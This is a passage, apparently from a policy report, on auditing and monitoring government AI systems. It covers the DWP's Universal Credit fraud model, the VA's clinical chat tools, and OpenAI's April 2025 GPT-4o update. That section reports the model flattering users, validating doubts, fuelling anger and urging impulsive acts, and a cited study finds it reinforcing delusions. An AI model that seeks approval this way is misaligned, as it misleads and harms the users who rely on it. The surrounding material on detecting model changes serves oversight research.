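The figure of 49.24 is less solid than the result for people aged 55 to 65, because people over 65 made up only 0.1% of the data and qualify for Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of every 100,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers reject 30% of those. For the same number of requests from people aged 55 to 65, applying the ratios gives 2,800 flags and a rejection rate of about 17%. Caseworkers would then approve roughly 2,300 flagged requests from the older group and 700 from the younger one. These base rates are invented, but whatever the true rates are, the older group goes through at least 2.8 times as many checks per request that end in approval.

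The results for nationality are harder to interpret. The National Audit Office concluded that the model over-referred non-UK nationals as well as older claimants, because it flagged them more often without being right more often. However, a well-functioning model would produce the same pattern for nationality if more of the fraudulent requests came from people claiming to be foreign nationals. Rejection rates by nationality in the random sample would help to settle this, but DWP did not publish them. Under either explanation, honest non-UK nationals face more than twice as many checks.

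DWP defines a "good" outcome as one where the two ratios are consistent, and in practice it accepted results in which both moved in the same direction. Couples passed because both their ratios were below 1, even though flags on their requests were correct only about a quarter as often as flags on single people's requests. People aged 45 to 54 failed, although their shortfall in accuracy was far smaller. The test will therefore miss some of the poorest targeting.

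Treating every rejection as a correct flag can also overstate the model's accuracy. A claimant who can't find the evidence in time may lose the advance and be counted as a confirmed fraud. DWP feeds review outcomes back into the model, so such mistakes could affect later scores. Nobody has shown that they do, but an outside reviewer could check by reopening a sample of rejections.

The delay was usually short for honest claimants who supplied the evidence. Half of those whose flagged requests DWP approved got their money within a day of asking, and DWP normally pays unflagged requests the same day. The median does not show how long the slowest tenth waited, and a long wait matters to people who asked for an advance because they cannot pay their bills.

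DWP concluded that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It also acknowledged that the model was working less well than expected for some groups, and promised to retrain it and measure the disparities again.

### The groups without data

DWP could test the model for bias on only one of the nine protected characteristics in Britain's Equality Act, which was age. It asks claimants optional questions about the others, but will not analyse the answers unless at least 70% of the relevant group has responded. Too few of the people whose requests the model flagged had done so. The rule is sensible, because those who answer may differ from those who don't, but it leaves DWP with no published measure of bias by race, sex or religion. The table also includes illness and couple status, but DWP warns that neither matches the legal definition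 of a protected characteristic.

According to Trendall, Amnesty International told the committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That claim is too strong, since DWP could follow up a sample of claimants or match its records with other data. But yearly assessments that rely on the same optional questions will probably all have the same gap.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, examined the role of nationality and closed its inquiry in August 2026 after DWP showed it classified material. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), IMA accepted that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. However, a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often if it relies on details that tend to go with it. IMA also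 drew on DWP's fairness assessment and transparency record, so much of its assurance came from the organisation it was examining.

### What persistence achieved

DWP went from ruling out publication to releasing tables of disparities and promising to retrain the model. It probably would not have done so after a single inquiry. Each answer that lacked detail gave the committee a reason to ask again, and DWP's reluctance became part of the public record. By July 2025, when asked in Parliament whether DWP collected data on false positives, the minister Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*, could point to the assessment DWP had published 11 days earlier. The ratios in that assessment do not show what share of flagged requests are honest.

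Campaign groups deserve some of the credit, along with the yearly cycle. Public Law Project got the 2024 results before the committee did and gave the committee evidence. Another group fought DWP in court for details of the model's data risks, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. These were fire alarms in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and the people raising them could take their evidence to the committee's regular hearings. Progress would probably have been slower with only the campaign groups or only the yearly cycle.

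Yearly reporting should also produce figures that people can compare over time, as it has for benefit payments as a whole. DWP has published estimates of fraud and error based on samples of claims since 2005-06, so the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) could show that Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5% in a year.

The comparisons are much weaker for the advances model. DWP calls its fairness analysis experimental and expects to keep changing the method. It estimated fraud in advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and at zero to £60 million in 2024-25, and these ranges overlap so much that the fall could be small. Schofield acknowledged that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure this fraud directly.

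The model also received less attention in 2026. The Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026), published in February, made recommendations about officials' errors, data sharing and spending plans, but none appears to concern the model. The National Audit Office did not mention machine learning in its July report on the accounts.

An audit of accounts concentrates on large sums, and the model saves about £1.5 million a year in a system that overpays by £9.9 billion. If the model delayed payments to thousands of honest claimants, the accounts would look no worse, because those people would eventually receive the right amount. The yearly audit therefore covers the model only when somebody chooses to include it.

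A finding can have less impact when auditors repeat it every year. The audit office has qualified DWP's accounts, meaning that it could not fully approve them, for 38 years in a row because of fraud and error. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Schofield told MPs that the qualification "maybe starts to lose its effect". The head of the audit office is considering a more lenient threshold than the present 1%, on the grounds that DWP could not realistically get fraud and error below that level.

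### Changes within the year

DWP retrains the model as routine maintenance, when its performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment reveals disparities. In its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withheld the model's version and how heavily it uses the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 2024-25 ratios describe one model or several.

A yearly ratio is an average, so it can conceal changes during the year. If the number of requests and the flag rate for UK nationals were steady, a figure of 2.27 for non-UK nationals could mean that the ratio was 2.27 all year, or that it was about 1 for six months and about 3.5 for the next six, after an update. The two cases call for different responses, and a DWP official with monthly figures would see the jump in the second almost at once. Moving the threshold could have a similar effect without any retraining,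 if one group's scores cluster just below the old cut-off. A yearly document, like the inventory of AI uses that US federal agencies publish, doesn't show such changes unless it lists them.

The figures were also old when they became public. DWP published the assessment three and a half months after the end of the year it covered, so the average request was about nine and a half months old. That is quick by audit standards, but the model had been in live service for 38 months before DWP published any full assessment. Big Brother Watch says the model scores almost a million requests a year, which would mean about three million in that time.

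The fix has also been slow. DWP promised retraining in July 2025, and in April 2026 Trendall reported that details would come in a separate "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP wrote to the committee about that assessment on 10 July 2026, almost a year after the promise, and the committee published the letter on 3 September.

DWP could cut much of this wait without giving auditors live access to the model. If it ran fairness checks every week in the early days, calculating the ratios does not explain the delay. It could give the audit office a dated list of retrainings and threshold changes, with the ratios before and after each one, and leave out details that would help fraudsters. The auditors could then go straight to the weeks when something changed.

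## An audit of Veterans Affairs chat tools that changed during the audit

DWP trains its own fraud model and knows when it last retrained it, even if it doesn't disclose the dates. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has given its staff two chat tools whose functions are harder to define, because people can use them for almost anything and a change of settings can give them new abilities. VA built one, VA GPT, and the other is Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff may enter patient information into both.

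The clinicians who use the chat tools work for the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics. VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) has more than 900 employees and has had a specific legal duty since 1988 to monitor the quality of VHA's care, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). In October 2025, VA OIG began reviewing how VHA staff used the tools in clinical work. It published the results in June 2026 in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). By then Copilot Chat could search the web, which neither tool could do during the review.

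Formally this was an inspection, which follows different professional standards from the Yellow Book, but the usual arguments about periodic audit apply to it.

### Eight months to report and ten more to fix

| Date | Event | Days from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Review starts | 0 |
| 20 October to 12 November | Government shutdown stops work for 24 days | 6 to 29 |
| 10 December | Last interview for an early memorandum | 57 |
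| 5 January 2026 | VHA receives a draft of the memorandum | 83 |
| 15 January | VA OIG publishes the memorandum | 93 |
| 5 February | Inspectors finish analysing the evidence | 114 |
| 19 May | VHA replies to the draft report | 217 |
| 11 June | VA OIG publishes the final report | 240 |
| April 2027 | VHA's target for all the fixes | About 550 |

The final report came out 126 days after the analysis ended, close to the four-month lag assumed earlier for a typical audit. VHA's reply arrived on day 103. VA OIG did not say when it sent the draft, so it is unclear how much of the delay VA OIG caused.

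VA staff slides show that Copilot Chat became available to all employees in July 2025, already approved for patient data. From then, clinicians used it for about six months before anyone outside the programme published a warning, and for 11 months before the full report came out. If VHA meets its target, the fixes will be in place 21 months after the July release.

### What the inspectors could see of clinical use

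A clinician who wants help with a note gives the tool clinical information, such as the transcript of a visit, and a prompt (a written instruction). The tool drafts text that the clinician can copy into the patient's electronic record. VA could not measure how often clinicians did this.

The inspectors found an app that two VHA employees had made for sharing prompts with colleagues. It held 135 prompts, and VA OIG classed 79 as clinical. Of those, 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising care and 6 for other purposes.

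It would be a mistake to conclude that 59% of chat use at VA is clinical. Hundreds of clinicians might use one of these prompts every day, while another might be something its author tried once. People who share prompts are also probably keener on the tools than their colleagues. The sample is good evidence on a simpler question, which is whether staff use the tools to write medical records at all. VA's AI leaders had told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines, and 56 prompts for drafting notes are enough to show that the comparison was wrong. (It was an odd comparison anyway, since neither tool could search the web when they made it.)

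The other evidence of use was even weaker. Two AI discussion sites on VA's internal network had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) notes that some outlets reported more than 15,000 staff using the chatbots, apparently by adding those two figures. The sum counts anyone active on both sites twice, and staff can read a discussion about a chatbot without using it on a patient's file.

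VA OIG did not measure how often either tool made mistakes. It took error rates from a 2025 study of AI-written clinical documentation by Elham Asgari and colleagues. The tools in that study hallucinated, or presented invented content as fact, at a rate of 1.5%. The study rated 44% of these hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The tools also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

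If the hallucination rate is per sentence, about 0.66% of sentences contain a major invention. For a 30-sentence note, and assuming that errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0066)³⁰ ≈ 18%

Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower the share of notes affected, and clinicians will catch some errors. More importantly, the study did not test VA's tools with VA's prompts, so the 18% figure only illustrates why a small error rate could matter.

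### Why an empty search does not show safety

VHA staff record medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA shares with the Defense Health Agency, the military's health service. The system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

A harmful error leads to such a mention only if someone notices and reports it, and whoever writes the report knows that AI was involved and thinks it worth recording. The system had no category for AI. The AI lead at VHA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a safety manager might file an incident under its outcome for the patient without identifying the chatbot's role.

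A simple model helps interpret the inspectors' result. Let *H* be the number of harmful AI errors and *q* the chance that each one produces a report mentioning AI. If the errors are independent and *q* is small, the chance of finding no mentions is about exp(−*Hq*). Suppose staff notice half of the harmful errors, report a fifth of those, and mention AI in one report in twenty. Then *q* is 0.005, and 200 harmful errors would still leave a 37% chance of finding no mentions. It would take about 600 errors to reduce that chance to 5%. These rates are invented, and the true *q* could be much lower. If nobody mentions AI in the reports, the search will find nothing, however many patients are harmed.

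The number of AI uses at VHA suggests that *q* was very low. VA's inventory listed 253 of them in January 2026, according to U.S. Medicine, and VA rated 68% of them high-impact. The search would have picked up mentions of those systems too. Some are only trials or plans, but it seems more likely that staff don't mention AI in safety reports than that none of these systems contributed to a reported error or near miss.

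Patients can't fill this gap in oversight. People who received Robodebt letters at least knew the government was claiming they owed money. Many veterans never read their medical notes, and those who find a false statement can't tell whether a chatbot or a tired doctor made the mistake. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from the people affected, therefore has little information to act on here, so someone has to look for the errors directly.

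### Records without labels

Checking existing records is also difficult, because VA cannot tell which ones AI helped to write. An AI draft looks like any other text once a clinician pastes it into a record.

If an update made one of the tools drop allergies from its summaries for two weeks, VA could fix the tool once somebody noticed, but it would have no list of affected notes to recheck. VA also can't compare error rates in AI-drafted notes with those in ordinary notes, though that comparison is probably the most useful thing a monitoring team could do. Saved chats would only partly help, because they would contain the draft but not what the clinician did with it.

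This also limits later audits. Michigan could recheck its old fraud cases because it knew which ones the software had decided. An inspector who returns to VHA in 2028 won't be able to do the same for notes written in 2025, even if VHA has started labeling new notes by then.

If clinicians have to tick a box to label a note, busy ones will forget, and a note that a doctor has completely rewritten might carry the same label as one pasted in unread. An automatic record of the tool, the version and the time would be more reliable, and it would let an auditor link a group of bad notes to a particular update.

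VA OIG recommended that VHA define the tools' permitted uses and who oversees them, evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact AI should apply to them, and include AI risks in its safety programmes. None of these three recommendations explicitly includes labelling AI-written notes, so VHA could carry out all three and still be unable to find those notes. In its reply, VHA promised "transparency mechanisms" but did not describe them.

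### Findings that the web-search change overtook

In January 2026 VA OIG wrote that neither tool could search the web, so their knowledge was not current. The final report added that VHA had "since reported" that web search was enabled for Copilot Chat. VA OIG did not say when the change was made or who decided on it. It also warned in a footnote that the report's present tense referred to the time of the review.

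Without web search, a chat tool can answer a clinician's question about a drug's recommended dose only from its training or from what the user pastes in. With web search, it can find newer guidance, but it can also include information from an unreliable page in a summary. Whether web search makes the tool safer overall depends on the task, and VA OIG tested neither version.

| Finding from the review | What would make it outdated | Position by June 2026 |
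|---|---|---|
| Neither tool could search the web | A change of settings | Outdated for Copilot Chat |
| Staff used the tools to draft notes | A ban, or a change in habits | No ban announced |
| VA had not classed the tools as high-impact | A decision by VA | VHA agreed to evaluate the safeguards |
| AI leaders had not coordinated with the patient safety centre | New working arrangements | Partly outdated, because the centre had joined a committee |
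| The safety-reporting system had no AI category | An update to that system | Update planned |
| VA could not identify AI-written records | Labels or usable logs | No specific fix announced |

Only one of these findings became outdated as a direct result of the web-search change. The others concern what VA and its staff did and would hold whichever model was running. The rejection of the search-engine comparison also stands. Copilot Chat is now more like a search engine, but staff who use it to draft a visit note are still adding new text to a medical record.

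A sceptic of audits could reply that the report stayed valid after the update because it contained so little about how the tools performed. If the inspectors had run 500 test cases and found that Copilot Chat left out important facts in 6% of its summaries, the update would have put that figure in doubt. Without such tests, the report stayed valid for longer but was less useful to doctors, because even on 5 February, when the inspectors finished their analysis, they could not have said whether that day's summaries were reliable.

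That objection is fair, and only frequent testing can answer it. The review did show why nobody at VA was required to do that testing.

### A monitoring duty that never applied

Federal rules require extra safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards for poor performance and harm. In medicine, high-impact AI broadly means AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health. VA put Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to visits and drafts notes, in this class. Most of the clinical prompts in the sharing app did a similar job, but VA had not classified VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, so the monitoring requirement never applied to them.

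Continuous monitoring could not have revealed this, because it starts only after someone decides that a system needs it. The inspectors found the gap by comparing how VA treated two kinds of tool with how staff used them. An outsider could have used VA's public inventory of AI uses to see how VA treated the tools. But the prompts that showed how staff used them were on an internal site, so the comparison required an office with access to VA's systems.

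VA had some grounds for its position. After the early memorandum, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, 2026). On that view, a draft note is not a "principal basis" for those decisions. One VA AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG accepted that this was consistent with the White House budget office's instruction to remove needless barriers to AI, but pointed out that the same instruction requires safeguards in proportion to risk.

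The inspectors made a similar argument about their own use of AI. They used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence for their audit report. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) covered this practice in September. VA OIG reasoned that its use was not high-impact because its teams do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions, and a VHA doctor could make much the same argument about using AI to draft a note.

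There is still a difference in how carefully the two groups worked. The inspectors used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the original material. VA had arranged nothing of the kind for clinicians, who got tips and an unvetted collection of prompts. (The inspectors' check has a weakness of its own. Comparing a summary with its source will expose an invented statement fairly quickly, but to find an omission someone has to read the whole source.)

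The inspectors recommended only that VHA evaluate whether the safeguards should apply, perhaps because the definition is arguable. VA's inventory suggests that it had not seriously considered the question. VA listed 215 of its 367 AI uses as high-impact and 152 as not, and according to Nextgov/FCW it placed none in the category for uses initially presumed high-impact but later determined not to be. If VA had considered the high-impact label for clinical use of the chat tools and rejected it, that category would have been the natural place to record the decision.

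### The memorandum as a faster audit

Before its final report, VA OIG warned in a short January memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. It also found that those fielding the tools had not coordinated with the patient safety centre.

The memorandum came out 36 days after the last interview for it and 10 days after VHA received a draft. To publish this quickly, VA OIG followed its usual inspection standards "except for the standard of reporting". In the earlier delay model, if audits never miss a fault, cutting the lag from four months to 36 days reduces the mean delay from 10 months to about 7 for yearly audits and from 4.5 months to 1.7 for monthly audits.

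Before the final report appeared, VA's AI leaders responded to the memorandum by giving the patient safety centre a seat on VHA's AI assessment subcommittee. The centre also planned to teach staff to recognise AI-related incidents and to work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the next version of the safety-reporting system.

VHA's patient safety staff saw the need for that category before VA OIG did. In 2025 the centre had asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the system's list of causes, but the agency had made no formal decision. The request began to progress after VA OIG published the concern behind it and sent copies to congressional committees.

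The memorandum contained no recommendations, so VA OIG had nothing to mark as open or closed. It also did not mention the 79 clinical prompts or the tools' missing high-impact status, findings that came only in June. The memorandum did not stop clinicians from using the tools in the meantime.

Another early memorandum had mixed results. VA OIG's *VHA Facilities’ Collection and Oversight of Specialty Care Call Data* reported that 13 of 15 facilities lacked essential data on patient calls. VA OIG had told the facilities about this in January 2026, but only 19 of 49 clinics planned to change their phone systems to capture the data, and seven facilities planned no such changes.

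How quickly auditors can report also depends on the kind of finding. A few interviews can establish that VHA has no process for tracking AI risks, but measuring an error rate takes a sample of notes, clinicians to mark them and time to settle disagreements. The error rate is also the figure an update is most likely to make obsolete. A fast memorandum therefore works best for findings about governance, which would have stayed valid for months anyway, and is much less useful for findings about a particular version.

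### Who is left to carry out the fixes

VHA agreed with two of the recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the one on permissible uses. The summary page for VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* listed all three as open in early July. Bureaucracy Times still gave April 2027 as the target date for each in November.

Several of the people responsible have left. FedScoop reported that Charles Worthington, a longtime senior technology and AI official at VA, left in March. John Bartrum, the under secretary for health who signed VHA's reply, resigned in July, less than a month after the report came out. His resignation left two of VA's three under secretary posts open (Kime, 2026). John Figueroa took over as acting head of VHA.

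The plan may survive these departures because VHA gave the work to committees. But VHA's National AI Institute and VA's Chief AI Office co-chair the workgroup writing the new guidance, and these two teams deployed the chat tools without involving the patient safety centre. Both teams know the tools well but are small. The National AI Institute had three staff when VA OIG wrote its memorandum.

Their workload will probably grow. VA plans to expand Ambient AI Scribe under a department-wide contract, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026). More clinicians will then have a drafting tool that VA is required to monitor, though the general-purpose tools will presumably remain readily available.

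VA OIG has said it will follow up. In the six months to March 2026, it closed 481 recommendations across all its work after VA provided evidence of progress. For the chat tools, the next change of settings would be a good test. VHA has promised assessments before deployment, ongoing monitoring and a regularly updated list of tools, but it has not committed to a fresh assessment when a listed tool gains a new ability, as Copilot Chat did with web search.

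## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a change that passed its tests

VA's inspectors learned from VHA that Copilot Chat had gained web search, whereas ChatGPT's users could see the April 2025 change for themselves. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within a week because it flattered people. ChatGPT is a consumer product, not a government service, but the episode is still a useful test of continuous monitoring because OpenAI probably watches its models more closely than most agencies could, and it later explained in some detail what its checks had missed.

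### Five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

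Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval. One user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*. OpenAI described more worrying behaviour, saying that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI detected the fault after about three days and had removed it after about five, whereas Michigan's fraud system made automatic findings for 22 months. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, so even five days exposed many people. OpenAI doesn't separate users' complaints from its internal signals, so it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to monitoring and how much to the complaints.

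### What the tests measured

OpenAI adjusts its models by rewarding some answers over others in training. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

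Before release, the model went through four kinds of check. It generally did well on fixed sets of test questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small number of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to it, and some said it "felt" slightly off.

No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because its test results were good, despite a few people's unease.

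A bigger trial would not have helped, because the new training reward favoured answers that users liked and the trial measured whether users liked the answers. Adding a million people would only have made OpenAI more confident that the update was popular.

Government could easily repeat this mistake. If a caseworker asked a sycophantic chatbot whether a claimant's story looked suspicious, it would tend to agree with whatever the question implied. Staff satisfaction, which is easy to measure and appealing to report, might go up while decisions got worse.

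### How updates reach government services

An agency that builds its own service on a commercial model often rents the model from a cloud company. Microsoft offers dated versions of models in Azure Government, a separate cloud for US public bodies. It describes a version's weights, the numbers that largely determine how a model behaves, as "fixed" once the version is generally available. The latest GPT-4o version on Microsoft's government schedule dates from November 2024, so the April 2025 update probably never reached agencies through Azure Government. But Microsoft's policy doesn't cover federal staff who use ChatGPT itself under the government-wide purchasing deals.

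Microsoft lets the agency choose one of three update settings for each standard deployment, according to its guidance. The service can switch when a new version becomes the default, with at least two weeks' notice, or only when the current version expires. The agency can also refuse automatic updates, but then the service stops working on the day the version retires.

Staying on a fixed version therefore only postpones the change. Microsoft normally retires a version 18 months after its commercial launch, though some last longer. It gives at least 60 days' notice, but the replacement usually arrives in Azure Government only about 30 days before the old version is retired. Agencies can test a replacement in the commercial cloud about 90 days ahead, if they are allowed to use realistic cases there.

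Agencies also need to check that they are testing the right replacement. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired the oldest version of GPT-4o in both its commercial and government clouds. It moved standard commercial deployments to GPT-5.1 and, where a match was available, standard government deployments to GPT-4.1. An agency using the government cloud that had tested GPT-5.1 could have prepared for the wrong model. The last GPT-4o version in Azure Government was due to retire on 1 October 2026, also to be replaced by GPT-4.1.

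Thirty days is too short for an audit office, which needs about four months just to get from evidence to a published report, but the agency could run its own test in that time. Checking 100 answers a day would give it 3,000, more than enough to distinguish a 4% error rate from a 2% one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes making such a test a formal requirement before deployment. The organisation using the model would write rules that its answers must meet, and an automatic check would block any new version that broke them until somebody had reviewed it.

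Reversing an update is harder for an agency than it was for OpenAI. Government clouds typically offer one version of a model at a time, apart from the 30-day overlap, and Microsoft does not extend retirement dates on request. If a fault appears in the second month after a switch, the agency may have no old version to go back to.

The dated version also covers only the model, so the agency or its contractor can still change the instructions, the documents the model searches or the tools it can use. Whether such a change counts as a significant modification depends on the applicable law.

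### Has the model changed, or got worse?

Researchers were measuring this kind of change well before the sycophancy episode. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had also stopped showing its working, and its average answer on this task shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

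Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. All 500 of its test numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The model's default guess had changed, but neither version was good at telling prime numbers from composite ones.

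Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the fall from 84% to 51% comes from this revised test. This change only partly answers the objection, because about two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out such easy cases. Zou told *Scientific American* (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was "very difficult to say" whether the models were improving or declining in general.

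Whether the model lost an ability or stopped using it makes no difference to a claimant who gets a wrong answer, but it matters to the monitoring team, because rewording an instruction may be enough to fix a change in behaviour. The dispute also shows how much the results depend on the test cases. In tests on primes alone, the June update seemed to make the model much worse, but tests on composites alone would have suggested that it made the model much better.

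Later researchers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether a model has changed at all. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to other people's software. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely next pieces of text. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers counted only jumps far outside the usual range. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public.

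They found none at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints and two at Microsoft's Azure, including one on GPT-4o, though they don't say that Azure Government was involved. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

Another method works even when a provider hides those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, so that even a tiny change to the model makes it favour one of them. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 a year for each endpoint, compared with 0.9 in the hourly study. However, they had picked mostly cheap endpoints, and government services may well change less often. One of the eight changes matched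 a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year using the probabilities or $2.20 using the near-tied prompts, so an audit office could afford either method. An alarm would show auditors when to look, but not what had changed or whether the change mattered.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers and found none that let an outsider verify that the model being served was the one described in its safety tests. Six had terms that restricted, or could be read as restricting, independent benchmarking. The technical obstacle is not fundamental, since one hosting company, Replicate, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents. An agency could ask for similar labels in its contracts, along with permission for auditors to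 test the model.

Auditors also have to test the product that people use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held long simulated conversations with GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website and through the developer API. Harmful behaviour such as reinforcing delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API. They also tested a GPT-5 endpoint that follows ChatGPT and is not guaranteed to stay fixed. Between tests in August and October 2025, the balance between its harmful and helpful behaviour reversed.

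### Adding up the evidence of errors

To find out whether answers are getting worse, someone has to check them and decide how many errors are too many. Ten errors in 200 answers might be a fault or bad luck. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is a standard way to decide while results are still coming in. Chauvin and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement on their own test.

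Suppose a system normally gets 2% of its answers wrong, and the agency wants to know if that rises to 4%. The monitor keeps a running score, starting at zero. Each checked answer changes it by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at 4% than at 2%:

- an error adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693
- a correct answer subtracts 0.0206, because ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206

If the score would fall below zero, the monitor sets it to zero. Otherwise, a long run of good results could push the score so far below zero that a new fault would take longer to detect. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

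One error raises the score by as much as about 34 correct answers lower it. At a 2% error rate, there are 49 correct answers for every error, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 4%, there are only 24, so the score rises by about 0.0079 per answer on average. With a threshold of 4, six errors in twelve answers would trigger the alarm, as would a longer run with the errors more thinly spread.

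A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. By the usual approximations, a threshold of about 4 gives one false alarm per 10,000 checked answers and detects the rise to 4% after about 410 answers. At 100 checks a day, that means a false alarm about every 100 days and detection in about four days. Raising the threshold to about 6.2 cuts false alarms to one per 100,000 answers but delays detection to about 690 answers, or a week.

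| Error rate rises from 2% to | Answers needed, at one false alarm per 10,000 | Answers needed, at one per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 1,000 | about 1,900 |
| 4% | about 410 | about 690 |
| 10% | about 60 | about 90 |

Each row assumes a score tuned to that particular rise.

A simpler rule sets the threshold at the natural logarithm of the desired gap between false alarms. For a gap of 10,000 answers, the threshold is 9.2, and dividing by the average climb of 0.0079 per answer gives a delay of roughly 1,160 answers, or 12 days. For a gap of 100,000, the delay is about 1,450 answers. The rule keeps false alarms rare enough, but it makes the agency wait longer than it needs to. At a threshold of 9.2, the true gap is well over a million answers instead of the desired 10,000, and the delay is more than twice as long as necessary.

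Even the slow version is far quicker than an audit. In the earlier example of a system making 1,000 decisions a day, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% meant 20 extra wrong decisions daily. A monitor that took four days to detect the rise would allow about 80 extra wrong decisions, compared with roughly 6,000 for a yearly audit that always detected it.

### The price of a checked answer

The four-day wait depends on reviewers checking 100 answers a day. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work a day, or more than two full-time staff for one system. An agency that can check only ten answers a day would wait 41 days on average.

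Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they catch every real error but also wrongly mark 3% of good answers as errors. The increase they measure is then from about 5% to 7%, which is harder to distinguish from chance, so detecting it takes about 730 answers instead of 410. A 3% false-alarm rate is modest for judgements that are at all subtle. When Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade the same chatbot replies, the correlation between their scores was only 0.41.

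Agencies will be tempted to use another AI model as the reviewer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers some support for this. In the paper's tests, most of the noise came from the model under examination, and a reviewer's consistent biases largely cancel out when the same reviewer scores the model before and after a change.

That only works if the judge stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a date-stamped version of GPT-4o, used as an evaluator, gave opposite results in May and June 2026 under the same procedure. With only eight runs a month, this is weak evidence of a hidden update, but an agency would be wise to test its AI judge occasionally on answers that have already been graded.

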